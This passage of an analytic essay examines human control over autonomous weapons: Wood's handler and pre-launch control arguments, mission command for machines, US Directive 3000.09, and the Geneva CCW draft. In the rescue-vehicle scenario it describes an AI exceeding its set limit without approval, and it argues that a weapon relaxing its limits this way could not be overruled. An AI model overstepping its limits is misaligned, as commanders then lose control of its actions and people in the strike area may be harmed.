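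But control in Wood's sense doesn't require much. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it negligently and criminally. If so, showing that someone controlled a weapon helps us decide whom to blame, but it is little evidence that the person understood what he was shooting at.

### The soldier who drops his rifle

The strongest reply to Wood comes from Suchman's idea of situated action. Wood's parameters are a plan, and after launch only the software is there to judge whether they fit the scene the weapon finds. If machines decide nothing and only execute processes, as Wood insists, then nobody judges at the moment of attack whether the person targeted is still a combatant. If the software does judge this, it is doing more than extending the commander's will.

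Wood can answer that a careful commander leaves very little to judge. This is convincing for tanks at night, because the choice of time keeps the bulldozers away from the weapon, but it does not help with surrender. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands goes from lawful target to protected person without moving, so no choice of place or time can keep him out of the area. The same is true of a man too badly wounded to fight. Even if one of the drones near Bakhmut had a clear picture of a man surrendering, nobody would have been watching the video.

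A shell cannot recognise a surrender either, and armies may lawfully use shells. Drones differ partly because they may search for a long time before finding anyone, whereas a shell usually lands within a minute or two of the order to fire. A drone can also get close enough to one man that a human pilot could see his hands. Wood accepts that people need to take more precautions as the time and distance between release and impact grow. For weapons that hunt people, that would mean either a very short search or software that reliably recognises surrender. Nothing in the reports of the test suggests that the drones had such software.

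The people who launched the drones near Bakhmut exercised their autonomy in deciding to attack that area, but gave up the ability to spare anyone in it. Losing that ability matters much less for the tanks in D-14, because a tank crew is unlikely to surrender in a way that a pilot would detect and the weapon would not. This could still happen if the crew climbed out with a white flag.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming cuts a drone's link, people's liability depends only on what they did before launch, when they had not seen the target. The software has learned to recognize a type of target, but nobody has shown it the actual object. He thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is observing it, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack.

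Wood thinks the decisions made before launch are the right ones to judge, but an inquiry would need a record of them. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave behind no operator logs or video, making violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The computers from Zaporizhzhia are an exception, since they preserved part of what people had decided, including the kinds of target, though apparently not the name of whoever had decided it. An army acting in good faith could keep a file for each launch with the area, the time limit, the target types and the responsible officer. Such a file would be most useful to people who doubt the good faith that Wood assumes.

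### Mission command for a machine

Armies already have a doctrine, called mission command, for subordinates who are out of contact. Commanders state their intent and leave subordinates to choose how to carry it out. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. NATO now treats it as its overarching philosophy of command.

Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until noon so that refugees can cross. The radio fails, the last refugees cross at ten, and enemy troops approach a ford downstream where the refugees are resting. The lieutenant should probably leave the bridge before noon, because she knows what the order was for. Australian doctrine calls this disciplined initiative and treats it as a duty. Such initiative gives her more autonomy in the liberal sense than a detailed order would, since she has to adopt the captain's purpose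 and work out for herself what it requires.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend the doctrine to machines. They think a commander should set a purpose and limits and let the machine act within them, rather than be required to control it, because an enemy can jam the link that control depends on and close supervision slows the machine down. The term "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier paper by Kate Devitt, who modelled her version on the directives that patients write about their future medical care.

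They explain the idea with a fictional rescue. A soldier is bleeding and needs surgery, but enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander instead briefs an uncrewed ground vehicle in ordinary language on the mission's purpose, its priorities and the intended result, which is to get the soldier into surgical care. The vehicle offers three routes with different risks, and the commander picks the second, which is partly hidden by trees. He delegates the driving but sets limits. The vehicle must put concealment before speed, report if the risk of detection rises too far, and notify him, with a recommendation, if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission back to him, as a human subordinate would.

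On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, adding 2 or 3 per cent. Then it reaches a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7 per cent. It sends a message, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working properly.

It is an easy case, though. The limit was 5 per cent, or three extra minutes on a one-hour journey, and the detour took a little over four. The vehicle was carrying a man to hospital, and the commander could still have objected while it was on its way. Even so, the limit needed interpreting, because it was unclear whether the time already lost to the dust counted towards it.

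An armed drone with permission to attack tanks inside D-14 could lose contact before the tanks drive out of the square towards a village. By the reasoning used in the rescue, the drone might relax the boundary to serve the commander's larger purpose and report afterwards. But a commander cannot withhold approval from a strike that has already happened. Wood's argument depends on the machine keeping to its limits when nobody is in contact with it, and the rescue vehicle exceeded its limits in that situation. A defender of meaningful human command could make some limits absolute, such as the boundary of an area where the machine may use force. The machine would then have less initiative than the lieutenant at the bridge, which seems right for a weapon.

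Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the doctrine only partly applies to machines. Following an earlier assessment by Bunker, they think machines can accept risk and be competent. Shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in some settings. Mutual trust does not apply at all, because a machine has no confidence in its commander, even though the commander can have confidence in it.

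That missing half affects more than morale, because a lieutenant who repeats a mission back to her captain has a chance to say that it makes no sense, or that the building he wants cleared is a school. The vehicle could warn about a blocked road or a high risk of detection. It had machine autonomy over the route, but it followed the purpose it was given, and nothing in the story suggests that it could have questioned that purpose.

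Hepworth and colleagues say there is no real gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a machine. They want accountability to rest on the norms and controls of the whole military unit. The chain does always exist, but the problem of many hands remains, since each decision in it may have been reasonable. Under ordinary mission command, a lieutenant who murders prisoners is responsible for the crime, and her captain may be responsible for failing to prevent it. When a machine takes her place, it is unclear who bears her share of the responsibility. Giving it to the unit may be fair if the unit trained and tested the machine badly, but this also makes it easier for the captain to avoid his share. The machine can make the problem worse by splitting its mission into parts and delegating them to other machines, which the proposal allows.

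### Humans as handlers

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes a model in which one person is clearly responsible, comparing a military machine to a combat assault dog and the person in charge of it to the dog's handler. A dog acts independently, and nobody can see what it is thinking. Armies use dogs anyway because handlers train with them for a long time and learn when they are likely to misbehave. If the dog attacks the wrong person, the handler is responsible, since deciding when to take off the muzzle is a central part of the job.

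Wood prefers this comparison to Sparrow's child soldiers, whom he considers too unpredictable to be a useful model. It also leads him to recommend that future handlers be there while the system is still learning, to see its mistakes and try to trick it. This advice is unusual because armies tend to buy a finished system and then teach people to operate it. After a mission, handlers should help find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. An officer may order a handler to carry out a task, but the handler must judge whether using the machine would be lawful and halt the strike if it wouldn't be.

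Wood thinks familiarity matters more for trust here than a technical explanation of how the machine works. Dog owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs do what they do. Drawing on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, Wood also separates trust in a machine as capable and reliable from trust in it as sincere and ethical. Often holding fire may make a weapon less reliable at striking but more ethical. By this standard, Kokhanovskyy's remark "we know everything will be dead" is praise for the drones' reliability and doesn't mention restraint.

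The handler is better placed than the officers who approved Lavender's names, because he has a recognised duty to refuse and, if the training goes well, some basis for doing so. Responsibility also falls on someone who took part in the earlier decisions, rather than whoever happened to be at the screen.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs fails in several ways. A fault can spread to many networked machines at once, unlike one dog's mistake. Machines do not panic, but they can fail from bad training data or enemy interference. It is unclear how a machine could be sincere. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. One bomb disposal soldier brought a damaged robot to the repair shop in tears and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and another ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests that handlers could work with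 a particular program and load it into a vehicle before each mission, so they would keep their partner if the vehicle were lost.

Familiarity with a machine can also mislead its handler. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk of its training made it favour a familiar signal. The soldiers might think it had bonded with him. A handler whose gut feeling rests on that belief will predict the vehicle's behaviour correctly only until the signal changes.

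Software also changes faster than dogs do. Small Wars Journal notes that an update or a new sensor could greatly expand a weapon's abilities within a week, leaving the handler with a weapon he only partly knows. It would also be hard to involve a soldier in training a model that a contractor builds from millions of images. If the army leaves the handler out of that training but still blames him, he becomes a scapegoat, much as Sergeant Tully would have been.

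The most serious difficulty with the handler model is distance. A dog is usually close enough to hear its handler call it back, but the drones near Bakhmut had no link, so a handler could have prevented the attack only by not launching it. For such weapons, the model amounts to Wood's argument about control before launch, with the sensible addition that whoever decides to launch should know the weapon well.

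### An order to kill everyone

An officer could give ten infantrymen the instruction Kokhanovskyy described, to go to a certain area and kill everything they see. Protocol I forbids ordering that there be no survivors, so soldiers who took the officer literally would have a duty to refuse. More probably, they would assume that he did not mean the wounded or anyone who surrendered, and one of them might ask. Soldiers sometimes obey such orders, and some have committed massacres, but each of the ten could recognise that something was wrong with the order and act on that.

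Neither model's subordinate can object that the purpose itself is wrong. The rescue vehicle can ask permission to take a detour, and a dog may balk because it is frightened or confused. In both models, the soldier's kind of autonomy rests with the commander or the handler, who has to exercise it before the machine sets off.

Engineers might be able to build some of a soldier's ability to refuse unlawful orders into the machine. A language model in 2026 can read an order to kill everyone, explain why it is unlawful and decline to help. An armed force could require such a check before launch, and it would probably stop some bad orders. It would still differ from a soldier's refusal, because the same armed force would decide which orders the check rejects and when to switch it off, just as somebody selected the mode that determined how the drones near Bakhmut attacked.

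## The US weapons directive and the Geneva draft text

Governments have tried to set out in writing how much of an attack a person must decide. Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023, binds only US forces. The other main text is a draft on autonomous weapons that governments have been negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Both texts call for human judgement but don't specify how much is enough or when a person must exercise it.

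### What the directive counts as autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an "autonomous weapon system" as any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, which FAS quoted when it came out, had "a human operator". The definition does not require sophisticated software or the ability to learn, and it omits the idea of a "self-directed" machine found in the Pentagon's earlier roadmaps. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searched for and destroyed enemy radars, arguably meets this definition.

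A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, may engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. The drones near Bakhmut were therefore autonomous, because they were set to attack whatever they found. The drone in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify, because "propane tanks" is a type of target, but the tanks at one petrol station might count as a group that the operators had selected.

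The directive regulates targeting software like Lavender very lightly. It doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, and it classes a weapon that finds targets and presents them to an operator as only semi-autonomous, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name still formally has that control. The definition therefore depends on whether a person makes the decision, and any requirement about the quality of that decision has to come from another rule.

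That other rule, the directive's best-known sentence, requires designs that allow the people in charge "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States told a UN meeting in 2016 that it had left the phrase flexible on purpose because the right level depends on the circumstances. Suchman's argument about rules gives this some support, since a vague rule can cover situations nobody foresaw. But somebody has to judge what is appropriate, and the word "allow" means a weapon can meet the standard even if the people using it never exercise the judgment it makes possible.

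Other parts of the directive are more definite. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit what the commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The fictional rescue vehicle that took a longer route when its message didn't get through would break this rule if it were a weapon. Operators must be able to understand the controls, and engineers must test the weapon against opponents who adapt.

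Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, but the third official changes. Each time, they have to verify seven points, including a legal review. This partly addresses the problem of many hands, because investigators could identify who had approved the weapon. The directive does not specify what should happen to officials who approve a flawed weapon.

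Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks can skip the senior review if they select only equipment as targets and an operator supervises them. This exemption probably covers air defences such as Patriot. Patriot would still need the testing and training, and its record in 2003 shows that a supervised defensive system can go wrong. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need.

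The directive brings in autonomy in the liberal sense by requiring the weapon to act in keeping with people's "intentions". This is close to Wood's view that a weapon can extend its user's will, and it has the same weakness when the commander's intentions are vague.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" for autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and much of it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without a human operator in the loop.

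### The rewrite that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version had appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force, and nobody outside the government can tell what the update will change.

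The memorandum gives some idea of its direction. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting artificial intelligence, but also to make sure the systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but does not define human judgement.

One provision requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system American forces depend on or prevent its use. In February the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over several matters, including the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A government has good reason not to want a supplier switching off its equipment during a battle. But if the provision also covers refusals that a developer trained into a model, a model trained to reject an order to kill everyone would keep that check only if the armed forces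 wanted it to.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the secretary of defense to ask what would protect troops and allies if a quick rewrite cut testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His Republican colleague Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date in six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should put the human role into law.

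The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the directive's standard into law. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and designs that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. A statute would be harder for a president to change than a directive, but this one would keep the directive's vagueness because the bill doesn't spell out what the judgement involves.

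### Counting the software as the weapon

*Defining Autonomy*, an essay by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes that "autonomous weapon system" cover any agent that can select and engage targets unaided, including software that commands munitions. Bondar and Mande accept the test of selecting and engaging targets, but think people wrongly apply it only to the object that explodes. In their view, the lethal decision is moving to the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. Under their definition, the whole chain from sensor to strike could count as the weapon.

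A strike early in the 2026 war with Iran shows why this is attractive. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that their reportedly outdated data listed as a military facility. Even thorough testing of the missile would not have revealed the error in the data.

Bondar and Mande think the United States should experiment with autonomy faster, and they point out that a single Ukrainian or Russian drone strike now takes three to six people to carry out. In their CSIS proposal, they look beyond the single machine, as Suchman and Weber do, but they still locate the decision in one place, the software. Suchman and Weber would ask about the officer who set the software's thresholds and the superior who wanted more targets.

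The essay also defines the new scope in two ways. The formal definition covers software that selects and engages without an operator, which excludes Lavender because an officer approved each name. Bondar and Mande then extend the scope to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". That would include Lavender and much else, possibly even a program that updates maps. If all of it needed senior review, the three officials might soon be approving software as quickly as the officers in Gaza approved names.

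Just Security argues for repairing the existing definition instead of writing a new one, mainly by fixing the idea of a specific target group. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Perhaps the drones are allowed to hunt them one by one, since an operator selected that formation. But the drones would have to identify which tanks had belonged to it, and if they made a mistake, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

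The article makes the directive sound vaguer than it is when it infers from the word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad a group. The directive's glossary explicitly rules out general classes of target. The scattered tanks are still a problem. A revised directive could address it by requiring the weapon to request operator input again, or stop, once it can no longer follow the targets the operator chose.

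Just Security also requests guidance on "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. The two proposals overlap here. It may be more practical to identify such software by how people use it than by what it could lead to. If officers act on a program's output without separate evidence, the program is making the selection and should get the same review as a weapon.

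### The Geneva draft, from December 2025 to September 2026

In Geneva, a group of government experts worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised between meetings. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), dated 18 December, prohibits attacks on civilians with lethal autonomous weapons and bars states from making or acquiring any that cannot be used lawfully. These rules mostly repeat existing law. The sixth paragraph is more distinctive in calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that delegates debated the phrase's meaning in September 2025.

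Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that in December the chair moved the phrase on human control from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to these weapons. If the law of war already requires human control, states are bound by that requirement now, but if it is a special obligation, they may be bound only once they accept an instrument that contains it.

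He also put "identify" back beside "select and engage" in the description of an autonomous weapon. Some delegations feared that this would narrow the scope, because a manufacturer might have a person identify targets, leave the rest to the machine, and claim that the rules didn't apply. The chair added a subparagraph to address this.

A new version followed on 5 June 2026, and in July the text became part of a draft report. ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, welcomes several of its provisions. One prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Paragraph 36 requires human judgement and control and lists four practical measures, and paragraph 39 calls for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The core demand is the same as in December. The main change in 2026 was that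 a chair's draft became a text that every member of the group, including the United States and Russia, had let through. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a committee preparing the review conference that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Geneva draft (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Commanders and operators, whose intentions the weapon must fit | People in a human chain of command |
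| Who interprets the situation | The weapon, after realistic testing | The weapon, if people can anticipate and limit its effects |
| Who can stop | Operators who can reach it; otherwise the weapon must halt outside its limits | Depends on what control is appropriate in the context |
| Who answers | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | People, and never the machine |

The US directive is more detailed than the Geneva draft text, as one would expect of an organisation's internal orders. Both texts allow the machine to interpret the situation and depend on the word "appropriate".

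### Control before the machine selects

A commander might launch a drone programmed to attack any military truck it finds in a certain area during a set period. Forty minutes later, it finds one. The commander chose the area, the period and the type of target, but nobody chose that particular truck. Delegations disagree about whether the commander exercised judgement and control over the attack.

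Türkiye thinks decisions of this kind can be enough. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegation said that the final report's references to control create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The American directive rests on a similar view. Its supporters can point to artillery, and they can argue that jamming would make a weapon useless if it needed permission for each shot.

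Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Many campaigners take this to mean that a person controls each attack while they can still see what the weapon is about to hit.

Existing law does not settle the matter. Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The commander complied by checking the area beforehand if the attack is the launch. But if it is the strike on the truck, nobody verified the target, unless software can do so on a person's behalf. The drafters in 1977 had little reason to distinguish the launch from the strike, because a shell lands soon after someone fires it.

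Türkiye's reading is reasonable up to a point, since no one exercises constant control over a shell or a torpedo at every phase. But a text that accepts any control exercised in advance would also accept a drone that loiters over a town for a day. How much can change between the last human decision and the strike matters more than whether that decision came before or after the machine selected its target. Nothing may change in a few minutes over open sea, but half an hour over a road is long enough for a soldier to surrender or a truck to fill with refugees. The Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states limit the duration, area and scale of such attacks and rule out weapons that target people. These limits would still allow people to exercise some control before launch, but would exclude the cases in which that control is least effective.

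### Responsibility that cannot pass to machines

The draft also states that people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes this and adds that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons.

Few people disagree with the draft's statement, and even Sparrow's argument that killer robots would leave nobody to blame depends on it. But the statement only rules out blaming the machine. It doesn't establish who is responsible, so it helps little when a machine does something unforeseen in testing.

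The sentence is more useful as an instruction to courts and armies not to end an inquiry at "the software chose it". But they may then blame whoever was closest to the event. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command", listing the operator first. An operator in Sergeant Tully's position, with two seconds to abort, could reasonably want the chain of command listed first. The campaign's addition matters here because it makes control a condition of blame, so an army would have to give an operator the means to judge before holding her responsible.

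### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. Before it, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The conference ended on 21 November without launching treaty negotiations. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block them, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. The parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument by consensus. This is some progress, since the earlier mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The parties left the choice between a binding protocol and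 a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that the law of war already governs these weapons. It also cited a 2024 paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Türkiye had already said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

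Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Most participating governments held that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. In den Bosch had described a related argument to Reuters in March, in a report that ThePrint carried. Because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, some governments think it leaves gaps in accountability.

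The opponents are right that the law already applies. Aiming an autonomous weapon at civilians is as illegal as aiming a rifle at them. But if existing law were clear enough, states would not have spent years disagreeing about what control it requires, or whether it requires any. The supporters' argument about gaps is also weaker than it looks, because a treaty can oblige an army to name a responsible officer and keep records, but it can't create fault where everybody behaved reasonably.

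The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted it, and Stop Killer Robots thought the mandate had been diluted. Supporters of a stricter text could also negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 without the United States or Russia. They would probably get a stricter text that way, but the countries whose autonomous weapons worry them most would not sign it.

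### Where meaningful human control came from

After the conference, the Red Cross renewed its appeal and asked for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The phrase entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article of Protocol I on reviewing new weapons. Its 2013 paper on British policy called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group later explained the idea with two cases that it expected most people to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is going on. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude the second case, where human control is only nominal.

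American delegates preferred the word "judgment". They argued in 2016 that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment if he only approved its recommendations by reflex. This fairly describes the officers who approved Lavender's names, and it is a better argument than the Pentagon's current one about always having a human in the loop. But it doesn't show that judgment is enough without control, because a person who correctly judges that a man is surrendering also needs some way to stop the weapon.

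Neither word had a theory behind it until 2018, when Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers in Delft, published one. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A driver who would brake for a child controls her driving in this sense, even if no child appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from a single person to a system of people and machines, and set two conditions for control.

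The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If the commander has a reason to spare soldiers who surrender, the system should behave differently when a soldier surrenders. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justly blame her for its effects.

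The reported attack near Bakhmut seems to fail the tracking condition, since nothing suggests that the drones would have held fire for a man with his hands up. It might still pass the tracing condition if whoever launched them knew this. In Gaza, the list kept marking men who had been given someone else's phone, so it did not track the reason for having a list, even with an officer in the loop. That officer was also a poor candidate for tracing, because he knew so little about how the software reached its results. A better candidate is whoever read the sample check and approved the list for general use.

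These conditions keep much of the liberal idea without requiring one person to do everything. They also settle part of the dispute in Geneva, because neither requires a person to be present when the machine selects its target. This helps states that want to rely on control exercised in advance, but the conditions are still demanding, because these states' weapons would have to respond to surrender, wounds and the arrival of civilians as the commander should want them to.

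Oddly, on this account, better software can increase human control without any person doing more. If a future drone recognised surrender reliably, the commander who launched it would control the attack better, though he would know nothing more about the people in the area. Some readers will think this is no longer what they meant by control.

Whether a weapon is under human control also depends on whose reasons count. A drone that killed everyone, as its commander wished, would track his reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid counting this as control by referring to *relevant moral* reasons, but people at war disagree about which reasons those are. A system that kept strictly to the Israeli army's reported limits on civilian deaths would be under control according to the people who set them, but critics object to the limits themselves.

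### Control over the decision to fight

Suchman takes up this kind of objection in a 2025 chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (pp. 151–168), where she returns to her Geneva testimony. She supports the demand for meaningful human control but thinks it is too narrow if it covers only military operations. She would extend it to democratic government, so that citizens could control whether and how their country goes to war.

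The US directive begins with the commander's intentions and the Geneva draft with the use of a weapon, so both take the war as given. But the pressure on the officers who approved the names Lavender generated came from well above them, and better rules for approving targets could not have removed it.

Democracies could also make some decisions about autonomous weapons that they mostly don't debate. CSIS notes that the Pentagon set up an office for autonomous warfare in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, some 240 times as much. Congress has to vote on that money, and its vote may affect how American forces share control with machines more than any definition in the directive. Legislators can attach conditions to the funding, such as reports on incidents and tests.

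Public control would not necessarily bring restraint. Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq in 2002, and most Americans supported it when it began, so the Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft were fighting in a war with democratic approval. Suchman could reply that the public had received false information about Iraqi weapons, and that voters without accurate information, like officers without it, have control in name only. That is a good reply, but few wars have met this standard. Secrecy makes it especially hard to meet for autonomous weapons, and the 2026 memorandum, for instance, provides for a classified annex.

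Another difficulty is that the people with the most at stake have no vote. Palestinians in Gaza could not take part in Israeli elections, and the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia had no say in Moscow. They were owed the respect Kant requires, whatever the attacking country's citizens had decided. Democratic control makes a government accountable to its own people, and only the law of war requires it to consider the people on the other side.

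Democratic approval should also not be part of the definition of meaningful human control. Walzer's division of responsibility between leaders and soldiers lets us hold a conscript to the rules of war even if his government is a dictatorship and its war unjust. If control over a weapon were meaningful only when citizens had freely approved the war, a Russian officer who launched a drone at a petrol station could claim that he never had meaningful control, even though he chose the target.

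Suchman's extension works better as a second demand alongside the first. A parliament can decide how many mistaken deaths its country will risk, whether its forces may use weapons that target people, and what records they must keep, and voters can remove members who decide badly. But those members will not be present when a soldier tries to surrender.
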